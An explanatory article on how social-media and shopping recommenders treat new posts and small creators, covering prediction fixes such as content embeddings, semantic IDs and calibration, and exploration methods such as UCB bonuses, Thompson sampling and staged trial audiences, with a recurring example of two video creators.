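The researchers measured centralisation, which is 0 if every account reaches the same number of participants and 1 if a single account reaches everyone while each of the others reaches one person. It was nearly twice as high in the ranked feeds (0.46) as in the chronological ones (0.24), but the reach of individual accounts points to a different conclusion about how much ranking concentrated attention.

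| Account | Participants reached, chronological feed | Participants reached, ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 |
| US president | 74 | 68 |
| The New York Times | 56 | 23 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 |
| Jack Posobiec, right-wing commentator | 31 | 63 |

Musk, who owned the platform, accounts for almost all of the increase. The measure depends heavily on the most widely seen account, and by a rough calculation it is just under 0.2 in both feeds without Musk. Large news organisations, which a simple rich-get-richer process should have favoured, lost much of their reach. The ranked feeds contained only about half as many accounts (11,800 against 22,900), but they also contained fewer posts.

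Efstratiou and colleagues then looked for traits associated with gaining or losing reach under ranking. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained reach, as did accounts that posted more content that stirs up conflict. Official business and government accounts lost reach. Follower count had no detectable effect once the analysis controlled for the other traits.

Small accounts may still have been at a disadvantage. The analysis measured the change from the chronological feed, where an account with more followers already reaches more people. It also left out accounts that fewer than three participants followed, so Ana, with twelve followers on the whole platform, would almost certainly not have been in the data. The researchers add that their findings are not necessarily causal, because the ranking had learned from what users liked.

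*Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found different influences on the same platform. It compared view counts on more than 40 million posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election, adjusting for each author's popularity. The typical post with a link to another website got about an eighth of the visibility of one without a link in the Ukraine data, and about a quarter in the election data. The visibility of RT and the Kyiv Independent, two news outlets of similar popularity, differed by a factor of twelve.

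Link penalties, decisions about particular accounts and differences in what readers want could each explain part of such gaps, and none of these is an early lead that compounds. An audit of Twitter under Musk therefore can't show how much rich-get-richer effects matter on TikTok, or even on today's X, which has since replaced much of its ranking system.

### Personalised and popular recommendations

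Music Lab had no personalisation, but an experiment on Spotify tested its effect. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries for two weeks in 2019, none of whom had streamed a podcast on Spotify before. Everyone was shown ten podcasts. The control group saw the ten most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country, while the treatment group saw podcasts that a model chose mainly from each person's music history.

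Personalisation raised the average number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. Each person listened to a narrower range of categories, while different people's listening became less alike. Unlike in this experiment, individual choices widened and total demand became more concentrated in the simulated online shop described earlier. Real experiments have also produced conflicting results. Holtz and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender reduced diversity across the whole group.

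The Spotify result suggests, but doesn't establish, that personalised lists give less popular creators more exposure than a single popularity list does. The researchers measured diversity across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. If everyone in each category listened to the same hit show, listening would still look diverse by this measure, but new podcasts would have no audience. Spotify also fixed both sets of recommendations in advance, so the experiment left out the repeated retraining that drives the feedback loop.

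### One boosted video

On Spotify, the effects faded quickly once the experiment ended. They lasted for weeks in an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the system kept learning from new data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform added a constant to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of them, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 recommendations an average user gets in a day.

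The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 users, those eligible for the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign week, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and had shown them too little of it to correct the estimate. They say the boost served as accidental exploration, producing the missing data that changed the system's later recommendations. In support, they found that the mix of videos in treated users' feeds shifted for weeks, mostly towards categories popular with celebrity fans. Time spent on live streams, which this system did not rank, did not change.

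Random assignment makes the lasting effect convincing, but the explanation is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in treated users' feeds rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, compared with 3.9% for games. That is odd if the system mainly learned that people wanted celebrities. The estimates also imply that a single clip of under about thirty seconds nearly doubled night-time use among people who received a reminder because of the boost. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out another explanation, that the videos made people more attached to the app as a whole.

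If the explanation is right, even a brief boost can correct a wrong prediction that the feedback loop would otherwise preserve, which could help Ana. But every celebrity in the campaign already had at least 100,000 followers, and the researchers measured how long viewers stayed, not how many people saw the celebrities' later videos. Experiments that gave creators extra traffic are better evidence on whether a temporary boost leaves an account with a larger audience.

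## Predicting the appeal of posts that have no history

If a model underestimates posts like Ana's, the platform can help her just by predicting more accurately. In the earlier example, the model predicted a reply rate of 1.2% when the real rate was 2%, and correcting that error was enough to lift her video above Velo's. Engineers have several ways to make such corrections, most of which replace the missing engagement data with other information the platform has, such as what a post contains or who made it. Pinterest's PinEqualizer, the system that Gudmundsson and colleagues describe, combines nearly all of these methods.

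### Finding where new posts drop out

A better ranking model can't help a post that the retrieval stage never selects. So at each stage of the feed, Pinterest's engineers track the share of incoming posts that are new and the chance that a new post reaches the next stage. If many new posts enter a stage but few get through, that stage is the bottleneck.

Suppose new posts make up 10% of the pool, 9% of the candidates that retrieval returns and 2% of the posts that people see. Then ranking is the stage to fix, as it was in Related Pins, the feed of suggestions below a Pin that someone has opened. In Pinterest's search engine, the weak stage was retrieval, but the engineers first had to check that enough new posts matched people's searches. They retrieved far more new posts than usual for a sample of queries, ran the relevance model on them, and found that relevant new posts did exist.

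Pinterest worked on the early stages first, which brought large gains even while the ranking model was still poor. It turned to ranking once that had become the main obstacle.

### Content embeddings

Many ranking models learn a separate embedding for each post from records of who engaged with it. This ID embedding usefully summarizes the audience for Velo's old videos, but it is close to meaningless for Ana's new one. A content embedding comes from the post's text, images or sound, so the platform can compute it before anyone has reacted. If Ben liked other videos with similar content embeddings, the model can predict that he will like Ana's.

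In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested removing ID embeddings and popularity counts from a model that retrieves new posts on a large platform. The model still had each post's topic, language and average rating. The number of posts that reached 1,000 impressions in a day rose by 3.3%, and the time people spent on new posts rose by 2.6%.

Some embeddings that describe content also depend on history. Pinterest had trained several of its embeddings partly on which boards people saved a Pin to, and these worked badly for new Pins on few or no boards. Adding embeddings based only on images and text helped.

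Content is still an imperfect guide to engagement. Two videos can show the same repair equally clearly while one presenter is much more enjoyable to watch. Ebrahimi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Warmer for Less* that people don't always engage with posts that resemble the ones they liked before.

In *IDProxy*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that adding ordinary content embeddings barely improved the ranking model at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform with over 300 million users. They instead trained a language model, which also takes images as input, to predict the ID embedding a post would have if it already had an audience. Before training, they scaled all the ID embeddings to the same length, because length tends to reflect popularity. After training, they adjusted the result to improve click predictions.

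The engineers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked post above an unclicked one. In tests on past data, IDProxy raised AUC by 0.14%, compared with 0.015% for ordinary content embeddings. In live use, the gain was 0.23% to 0.32% for posts less than a day old, about twice the gain for posts in general. Users also opened 0.39% more posts. These are small improvements to an already strong model. IDProxy learns only from posts with enough past interactions, so it is probably least reliable for a video unlike anything that already has an audience.

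### Semantic IDs

An ordinary ID is an arbitrary number, so what a model learns about post 58,201 doesn't carry over to post 58,202. A semantic ID is a short sequence of codes derived from a content embedding, so similar posts share some codes.

To build a semantic ID, the system finds the point nearest to the embedding in a fixed set of numbered reference points, records that point's number and subtracts the point from the embedding. It then repeats the process on the remainder with another set of points. Suppose the embedding of Ana's video is (0.9, 0.4). The nearest point in the first set is number 3, at (1, 0), which leaves (−0.1, 0.4). The nearest point in the second set is number 7, at (0, 0.5), so the semantic ID is 3-7. A different repair video at (0.9, −0.4) might get 3-2. Since both IDs start with 3, the model can apply some of what it has learned about the other video to Ana's.

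*Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) reports that semantic IDs could replace ordinary video IDs in a YouTube ranking model. The replacement improved predictions for new and rarely watched videos without reducing overall quality. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used semantic IDs successfully in ranking. Pinterest also found them helpful for new posts.

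They have worked less well in generative recommendation, where a model produces the ID of the next post one code at a time. To recommend a new post, the model has to produce its whole sequence of codes, but it tends to produce sequences that were common in training. In one test in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026), the right new item appeared in the top ten only 0.34% of the time. Using fewer codes doubled that to 0.68%, but made recommendations of established items less accurate. *Purely Semantic Indexing for LLM-based Generative Recommendation and Retrieval* (2025) identifies another cause. Many systems add an arbitrary final number to separate items that have the same codes, and a model can't predict that number for an item it has never encountered.

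At YouTube, a generative model often returned older videos unless engineers restricted it to recent ones. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a test in which a model restricted to videos from the past week supplied extra candidates for a feed of short videos. Views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%. But the restriction only filtered videos by age and did not make the model better at predicting the appeal of new ones.

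Semantic IDs can also change when the same item is described differently. In an experiment reported in *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026), the embedding of an alternative description still matched the right item in 99.57% of cases, but 38.4% of the semantic IDs changed. If the same holds for social media posts, rewording a caption could change the prediction for Ana's video.

### Filling in missing features

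In the first minutes after Ana posts, her video may not have an embedding yet, and a crude default value would count against it. PinEqualizer instead fills each position in the embedding with a random number from a normal distribution that has the same mean and spread as Pinterest's posts at that position, so the new post resembles an ordinary one.

This is only a stopgap, because the random numbers contain no information about bicycle wheels. The system also draws each number separately, so the combination may not resemble any real post.

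A better solution is to compute the real embedding sooner. *Memory Layer* (2026) cut the delay in updating embeddings from about five minutes to 20 seconds and made four other changes, including a larger store of embeddings. These changes improved the retrieval of new posts, which more than doubled views of videos less than five minutes old and raised views of those less than an hour old by 6% to 7%. The share of new posts that reached 10,000 views within three days rose by 5% to 6%.

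### Hiding engagement data during training

Feature dropout reduces a model's over-reliance on past engagement counts by hiding some of them at random during training, so the model must also learn to predict from content. At Pinterest, hiding each count independently worked better than hiding them all at once. The trained model gave more weight to content and less to past engagement. The engineers did not hide viewers' own histories, so the feed remained personalized.

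The drawback is that the model also relies less on engagement counts for old posts, where they are informative. When Ebrahimi and colleagues, who also work at Pinterest, tried dropout in the ranking model for Related Pins, their measure of how well the model ranked new Pins that people saved fell by 1.02% in tests on past data. Gudmundsson is an author of both papers, but neither explains the difference. The result may depend on which counts the engineers hide, a choice that Ebrahimi and colleagues call difficult.

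Two other changes partly avoid this drawback. PinEqualizer gives the model each post's age and lets it combine age with other features, so it can rely on content when a post is an hour old and on engagement once there is enough of it. Ebrahimi and colleagues added a direct path from the content features to the last part of the model, because engagement history had dominated training. This made the model about 5% larger and increased saves of Pins less than 28 days old by 5.98% in a live test.

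### Calibration by age

A model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average, so that posts with a predicted reply rate of 2% get replies from 2% of viewers. A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about new posts. Suppose it predicts a reply rate of 1.2% for every post. Old posts, which get 95% of impressions, have an actual rate of 1.16%, while new posts have a rate of 2%. The average across all impressions is 1.2%, so the model appears accurate.

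Calibrating new and old posts separately exposes the error. The platform would then multiply predicted reply rates for new posts by 1.67, raising the score of Ana's video from 0.087 to 0.127. PinEqualizer does something similar by including categories such as "new" in its calibration step.

This correction is crude, because it raises good and bad new posts alike. The platform also has results only for the new posts it chose to show. If those were the better ones, the correction will raise the rest too much. A new post can also come from an old account. If most of the impressions of new posts go to accounts like Velo, the calibration will mainly reflect how Velo's new videos perform, and the model may still underestimate Ana's.

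Ebrahimi and colleagues used a stronger method, adding a penalty during training whenever the average scores of new and old Pins differed. Among Pins that people had engaged with, their original model had scored new ones 8% to 14% lower than old ones. For Pins that people had clicked, the gap shrank from 13.65% to 0.53%. In a live test, saves of new Pins rose by 7.88%.

But the penalty relies on new and old Pins being about equally appealing. If new ones are less appealing on average, closing the gap gives them too much exposure, and part of the correction is really an equity boost. When the team combined the penalty with the direct path and a third technique, which blends pairs of training examples, clicks and saves on new Pins each rose by almost 10% without harming overall engagement. This is good evidence that the changes did viewers little harm, but weaker evidence that the new scores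 were more accurate. More accurate scores should raise total engagement, though new Pins may be too small a share of the total for a rise to be visible. In search, a strong version of the penalty made results less relevant, so Gudmundsson and colleagues had to use it much more cautiously.

### Starting from a prior

Once a post has some reactions, the platform has to decide how much to trust them. PinEqualizer combines them with a prior, which is an estimate made before any reactions arrive:

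Estimated engagement rate = (aN + e) / (N + n)

Here a is the prior estimate, e is the number of engagements so far, n is the number of impressions so far, and N is the strength of the prior, measured in impressions. Suppose the prior is 4% with a strength of 500, and the post gets 10 engagements in its first 100 impressions. The estimate is (20 + 10)/600, or 5%, which is closer to the prior than to the observed rate of 10% because the prior has five times the weight of the 100 impressions. If the post keeps up the 10% rate for its first 1,000 impressions, the estimate reaches 8%.

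A strong prior limits the effect of luck. With a prior strength of 500, one like in five impressions, an observed rate of 20%, would raise the estimate only from 4% to 4.2%. But a strong prior also takes longer to correct if it is wrong. Ten engagements in 100 impressions would raise the estimate to only 5%, compared with 8% if the strength were 50.

Pinterest first based the prior on the creator's past engagement. It later trained a model to predict the prior from content and from data from outside Pinterest. Many merchants, for example, send Pinterest their sales records, so a product can be new to the site and still have a long sales history. Gudmundsson and colleagues found such data very effective, but it helps only people who have already succeeded somewhere else.

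A prior based on the creator's record has the same weakness. Suppose Velo's videos have an average engagement rate of 8%, and the platform assigns 4% to accounts with no record, such as Ana's. Each posts a video with a true rate of 8%. Velo's estimate starts at the correct 8%, while Ana's starts at 4% and, with a prior strength of 500, takes about 1,500 impressions to reach 7%. She may never get that many, because the low estimate keeps her video low in the feed. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that when a recommender takes account of who made a post, it can help new uploads from creators the viewer already knows, but not those from other creators.

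The 4% may even be correct on average, since new accounts include spammers and people who post once and lose interest. In that case, prediction correction would not justify raising the prior for all new accounts, even though the platform is still underestimating Ana. Better information about her video might reveal the error, but otherwise the platform can find out only by showing the video to people.

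### What the changes achieved at Pinterest

PinEqualizer uses the blended estimate to choose promising new posts for a dedicated corpus, from which retrieval takes a certain number of candidates. A post leaves the corpus when it graduates, or when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is low. Until then, Pinterest calls the post under-explored. The table shows how much the main changes increased engagement in Related Pins.

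| Change | All new posts | Under-explored posts |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated corpus | +7.75% | +16.92% |
| Retrieval through boards, with extra weight for unexplored posts | +3.91% | +3.71% |
| Better features in retrieval | +2.48% | +3.97% |
| Better features in ranking | +5.57% | +18.52% |
| Better model design in retrieval | +5.95% | +5.52% |
| Better model design in ranking | +8.63% | +6.57% |

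The dedicated corpus and the ranking features had by far the largest effects on under-explored posts. The dedicated corpus gives new posts special treatment by reserving places for them among the candidates. The ranking features, such as better content embeddings, instead correct predictions of a post's appeal. They helped under-explored posts over three times as much as new posts in general, as one would expect if they make up for missing engagement data.

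Each figure adds up the gains from separate launches since 2024, so a large figure may partly reflect the number of launches. Engagement with new posts could also rise because people see more of them. Pinterest guarded against this by strictly limiting how much each launch could reduce overall engagement.

Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that correcting predictions reduces the need for explicit exploration. If the model wrongly gives Ana's video a score of 0.087, the platform has to add more than 0.03 to show it above Velo's. The platform doesn't know which new posts the model has underestimated, so it has to add the same bonus to all of them, and viewers see many weak posts. If better features raise Ana's score to 0.127, her video needs no bonus, and the weak posts don't get one either. The platform can then limit its trials to posts whose appeal is still uncertain.

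The reasoning is sound, although the results in the table don't measure how much exploration it saved. Pinterest still adds bonuses for uncertainty, because a model that has long ranked new posts too low leaves little data about them to learn from.

### Language models as a source of predictions

A language model can estimate a post's appeal from its text before anyone has seen it. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics platform that recommends readers' comments to draw people to new titles. They asked GPT-4.1 to estimate how often people would click each comment, and used the estimate as a prior with the weight of 40 impressions. One version adjusted the estimate for the viewer's gender. Another raised it for comments that conveyed what was distinctive about a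 comic. Each version and a control with an uninformative prior had about 595,000 users over four weeks.

For comments with fewer than ten previous impressions, neither version had a clear effect. For those with 10 to 49, the gender version raised the click rate by 9.5% and the content version by 7.8%. The content version later hurt the click rate, which was 5.7% below the control's over the whole test. The gender version's overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Both versions also concentrated impressions on fewer comments, so a prior can help the newcomers it favours while leaving others with less exposure.

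LinkedIn uses a language model to retrieve posts for its feed. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025) adapted Meta's Llama 3 to turn posts and members' profiles into embeddings. Engagement rose, especially among newer members, but this result is about new viewers, whose cold-start problem differs from that of new authors. The model's input for each post includes the author's name, job title and company, along with counts of likes and views, so an established author's advantages can also affect the embedding.

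Evidence about truly new items is hard to get. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), a recommender based on a language model made its largest gains on the items that were rarest in its training data. But *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that, in its own test, items missing from the recommender's training data may have appeared in the text used to pretrain the language model. A famous novel, for example, would not be new to the language model even if researchers left it out of the recommender's training data.

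Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, avoided this by using Netflix titles released after the language model's training had ended. For titles with plenty of viewing history, they report beating Netflix's own ranking model by 8% at predicting which unfamiliar ones people would play. For new titles, they compared language models only with one another. Combining two training methods worked best on the established titles, but one of the two alone was better at predicting which unfamiliar new titles people would play.

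Language models also have a popularity bias. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two sources of this bias, the pretraining text and any recommendation data later used to adapt the model. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the bias is weaker than in traditional recommenders, but that this adaptation can strengthen it.

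Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, traced the first source using OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in that text, then had two models compare them in pairs by popularity. The smaller model's rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the counts, and the larger model's had a correlation of 0.80. This shows that the models absorb a record of who is already well known. It doesn't show that they would recommend famous names more often than viewers want, because the researchers asked about popularity directly. Velo may be in that record, but Ana almost certainly isn't. Leaving names and engagement counts out of the model's input would reduce Velo's advantage but also remove information that helps to predict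 engagement.

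## Showing new posts to a trial audience

Better predictions narrow the range of plausible engagement rates for Ana's video, but X has to show the video to people to find out where in that range its rate falls. This is called exploration. X gives up the engagement it would have gotten from showing Velo's video instead, which is worthwhile if what X learns changes what it shows to enough people later.

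In the earlier example, a trial of 100 impressions lost 3 points and gained about 17. The same trial would not be worthwhile for a clip about this afternoon's race, which few people will want tomorrow, or for a post whose best plausible score is still below Velo's. A feed that always shows the post with the highest predicted score gives new posts a trial only by accident. Engineers call the general problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who must play each of several slot machines to learn how well it pays.

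### Random slots

The simplest method gives unknown posts some places at random. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed it in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* for search engines, where new pages ranked low because few people had visited them or linked to them. Their procedure ranks established pages by popularity and puts new pages in a separate list in random order. The k − 1 most popular pages keep their places. Each later place goes to the next new page with probability r, and otherwise to the next most popular established page. If k = 2 and r = 0.1, the most popular page stays first, and the other nine results on the first screen include 0.9 new pages on average.

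The researchers tested a cruder version on a joke website, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. For one group, the site inserted new jokes just below 20th place. That group's share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher than that of the group whose jokes were ranked strictly by popularity. But each condition had only one group, so luck may explain some of the difference, as early luck led identical markets to very different outcomes in the Music Lab experiment.

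*Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) describes almost the same procedure for online shopping, except that new items with higher predicted relevance are more likely to be drawn. The coin flip still doesn't depend on how much data the platform has about an item. An item with 5,000 impressions triggers it as often as an item with none, as long as both count as new.

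### A bonus for uncertainty

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to each post's score, and the bonus is larger when the platform knows less about the post. A post can then rank high because it is probably good or because it might be. Gudmundsson and colleagues use a simple version at Pinterest:

Bonus = a / √(1 + b × impressions)

The constant a sets the size of the bonus and b sets how fast it shrinks. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the bonus falls from 0.05 for an unseen post to 0.025 after 300 impressions and 0.005 after 9,900.

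This bonus would lift Ana's video from 0.087 to 0.137. If Velo's video has had 9,900 impressions, its total is 0.122, so Ana's ranks first. After about 100 impressions, her bonus falls to 0.035, and her video stays ahead only if people's reactions have raised its estimate. In Pinterest's search engine, the bonus also depends on relevance, and posts below a minimum relevance get none. Otherwise, someone searching for wheel repair might be shown a cake recipe because it has had few impressions.

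The formula gives the same bonus to any two posts with equal impressions, even if Pinterest has far more experience with posts like one of them. The neural linear method takes that experience into account. Just before its final prediction, a neural network has reduced each pairing of a viewer and a post to a list of numbers, φ. The bonus is

α √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where H = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum runs over past impressions, I is the identity matrix, and α and λ are constants. The bonus is larger when the data contain fewer similar pairings. In the simplest case, φ records only a post's topic, and the bonus reduces to α/√(λ + n), where n is the number of past impressions in that topic. With λ = 1, a new post gets a bonus of α/10 in a topic with 99 past impressions and α/100 in a topic with 9,999.

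The bonus measures how unfamiliar a type of post is. A brilliant presenter in a crowded topic may get almost no bonus, because the platform already has plenty of data on ordinary presenters there. This problem may be small in practice, since φ can also reflect a post's age and past engagement. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the method's uncertainty estimates on a large short-video platform were higher for new and less popular videos.

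In Pinterest's Related Pins feed, the simple bonus raised engagement with under-explored posts by 3.12%, and the neural linear method added another 5.32%. Both gains are well below the 18.52% from better ranking features. Pinterest kept the simple bonus in an early, lighter ranking step because it is easier to interpret.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each post, the platform keeps a probability distribution over the engagement rates that the post might have. When a viewer arrives, the platform

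1. draws one rate at random from each post's distribution,
2. shows the post with the highest draw,
3. records whether the viewer engaged, and updates that post's distribution.

A post with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high number and gets a showing.

Suppose Ana's video starts at Beta(2, 48), as if it had received 2 engagements in 50 impressions. Velo's video has so much data that its draws fall close to 8%. For the first viewer, the draws are 3.1% for Ana and 8.2% for Velo, so the platform shows Velo's video. For the second, they are 9.4% and 7.9%, so Ana's video gets its first impression. If the viewer likes Ana's video, its distribution becomes Beta(3, 48); if not, it becomes Beta(2, 49). The table shows a run in which Ana's video does well.

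| Ana's impressions | Engagements | Distribution | Average draw | Chance of beating a draw of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(2, 48) | 4.0% | 9% |
| 20 | 3 | Beta(5, 65) | 7.1% | 34% |
| 60 | 8 | Beta(10, 100) | 9.1% | 63% |

If the first 20 viewers had all ignored the video, its chance would have dropped to 2%. It could still recover, but slowly.

Su and colleagues combined this approach with the neural linear method. They took the predicted chance that a viewer would finish a video and replaced it with a random draw around that value, using the neural linear formula to set the spread. In a six-week test, positive interactions rose by 1.49% for videos less than an hour old and by 2.55% for those up to three days old.

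The outcome depends heavily on the starting distribution. Many systems use Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Ana's video would then beat Velo's 92% of the time. Instant updates would soon correct this, but at the games platform Roblox, data reach the algorithm three to seven hours late, and a weak new item can waste many impressions in that time.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, therefore choose the chance that a newcomer will beat the current best, such as 3% or 10%, and calculate the prior that produces it. Roblox tested this for 20 days on the thumbnail images that advertise games. The share of impressions that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% with the 3% setting and to 50.6% with the 10% setting. The old system also erased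 the records of all existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so some of the improvement must come from ending that practice rather than from the new prior.

New thumbnails won about 72% of the time whether their trial share was 3% or 10%. Roblox still chose 10%, partly because game developers could hardly see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt that their new thumbnails were not getting a fair trial.

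Some platforms deliberately start with an optimistic estimate of a newcomer's quality. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studies an app store that assumes new advertisers are of fairly high quality, so that they can win ad auctions while the store learns how good they are. Of the advertisers who first bid in one week, 80% got at least 100 impressions over the next six months and 20% got more than 1,000.

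Optimism can fail when ranking models already overestimate items with little data. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened at the shopping platform Taobao, where boosting under-explored content brought no significant gain in discovery. Pinterest found that its models underestimated such items, so a platform has to check which way its own models err before it decides how large a bonus to give. When Fan and colleagues focused instead on items that the ranker had scored highly but never shown, viewers discovered 3.47% more categories and finished 2.62% more videos. This approach would help Ana only if her video already had a high score.

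### What a trial costs

The number of impressions needed to estimate an engagement rate p to within a margin E, at 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Estimating a 6% engagement rate with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 2,170 trial impressions per post. A million new posts a day would therefore need 2.17 billion trial impressions a day. If 50 million people each see 400 posts a day, trial impressions would make up about 11% of the posts they see.

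Platforms therefore use smaller trials, which are much less accurate. After 100 impressions, the margin of error around a 6% engagement rate is 4.7 percentage points either way. Suppose good posts have an engagement rate of 6% and weak ones 3%, and a post passes if it gets at least 5 engagements in 100 impressions. Then 28% of the good posts fail and 18% of the weak ones pass. If 5% of the million new posts are good, the platform rejects about 14,000 good posts every day, and only 17% of the posts that pass are good.

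*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) argues that cheap AI-made video will make this much worse. Viewers' time is limited, so if uploads grow tenfold, either each post gets a tenth of the trial audience or trials take up ten times as much of the feed. In the paper's toy model, posts have to pass trials with 100, 500 and then 2,500 viewers. Almost all the posts that reach the top level are good until uploads have tripled. When uploads reach ten times the original number, with no increase in good posts, only about 12% of the posts at the top level are good.

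Zou and Xu invented the model's parameters. When they varied them one at a time, good posts became a minority after anywhere from a threefold to a fortyfold increase in uploads. They also have no platform data on how fast uploads are growing. The model gives every upload the same trial, whereas a real platform can use a post's content to decide whether to give it one. Zou and Xu doubt this would be enough, because they think automated screening can reject incompetent videos but can't identify which videos express something well.

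### Staged audiences

A platform usually needs to know only whether a post is better than whatever it would replace, rather than the post's rate to within one point. For many weak posts this becomes clear early, so the platform can start with a small audience and extend the trial only for posts that do well. The table continues the example, with a second stage of 900 impressions for posts that pass the first.

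| Rule after 100 impressions | Good posts dropped | Weak posts dropped | Trial impressions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All continue | 0% | 0% | 1 billion |
| Continue with 3 or more engagements | 6% | 42% | 640 million |
| Continue with 5 or more engagements | 28% | 82% | 290 million |

The strict rule saves the most impressions but loses more than a quarter of the good posts. It makes sense to start with a low threshold and raise it as the data become more reliable.

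*AliBoost* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba tests new items in stages on its shopping platforms. Each stage has a larger budget of impressions than the one before. To move up, an item's click rate must beat the average for its category by a margin that grows from stage to stage. Items that fall short leave the programme. Each item's starting stage depends on its predicted appeal, with the top 10% starting at the third stage and the bottom 70% at the first.

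Compared with a single fixed budget, three stages raised the click rate of new items by 9% and the number of ordinary recommendations those items received per trial impression by 13%. A fourth stage added almost nothing. When the engineers removed the exit rule, the number of items that reached 10,000 views a day fell by 12%, presumably because weak items used up impressions that could have gone to better ones.

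### Matching the trial to the post

Equal trials also waste impressions on posts that would succeed anyway. Velo's new video will find an audience through followers, so a trial adds little. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that predicts how likely a post is to become "discoverable" after a trial of a given size, meaning that the main recommender goes on to show it at least a set number of times.

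Suppose the largest trial allowed is 1,000 impressions and the platform aims for a 90% chance of success. If Velo's video would reach 90% with 100 impressions, it gets 100. A post that would reach only 60% even with 1,000 gets the full 1,000, because the trial could determine whether it succeeds. A post with a 5% chance gets impressions in proportion to how well its first viewers react. Google keeps some trials for such posts in case the model is wrong.

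The model was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.96. After the launch, trial impressions shifted from popular posts to less popular ones, though the paper doesn't report how many more posts found an audience. The high accuracy is only partly reassuring, because the model learns to predict what the main recommender will do. If that recommender wrongly shows videos like Ana's to too few people, the model will correctly predict this and may recommend a smaller trial.

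### Separate pipelines and graduation

Even with a bonus, a new post in an ordinary ranking has to compete with established posts, so some platforms reserve places for new ones. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, by Wang and colleagues at Google, describes a feed with one place set aside for recent videos with few positive interactions. A model retrieves 50 candidates, a filter removes those that have already had enough exposure to leave the trial, Thompson sampling picks ten of the rest, and the main ranker chooses one. In a one-month test, 7.2% more videos reached 1,000 impressions in a day.

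The engineers then split requests between two retrieval models. A content-based model handled 80% of requests and looked for videos with fewer than 200 positive interactions. The other model, which learned from new reactions within a couple of hours, handled the rest and looked for videos that already had some positive interactions. On its own, this faster model was poor at finding unseen videos. Using both models increased by 1.6% the number of videos that later got 1,000 positive interactions outside the reserved place. *Online Matching* (2023) describes another Google system for fresh YouTube videos, which uses a form of UCB that many servers can update in real time.

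A reserved place needs a rule for when posts leave it, or successful posts will keep occupying it. Google's 2023 system removes a video once it has enough positive interactions for the main recommender to select it. Pinterest sets its threshold at the point where posts' engagement rates become much less erratic.

When a trial's length is measured only in positive reactions, the posts with the lowest engagement rates get the longest trials. A post with a rate of 6% takes about 1,700 impressions to collect 100 engagements, while a post with a rate of 1% takes 10,000. Pinterest therefore also drops posts whose rate is low even on an optimistic estimate.

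Booking.com boosts new properties only during their first 30 days on the site. It ranks them with a separate model and boosts a limited number in each search (Khaili, Kofman and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-funnel Recommender System for Cold Item Boosting*). The boost lowered the share of visitors who booked by 0.09%. A time limit is simple, but a property that nobody saw in its first 30 days loses the boost before the site has any data on how visitors respond to it.

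Su and colleagues tested whether videos that graduate from the trial then succeed without help. They divided viewers and videos into two groups, and each group of viewers saw only its own group's videos. This prevented interference from videos that became popular through the trial and would otherwise have appeared in the control group's feeds. In the treatment group, the platform reserved places for new and little-seen videos. The researchers counted only the interactions that came after graduation.

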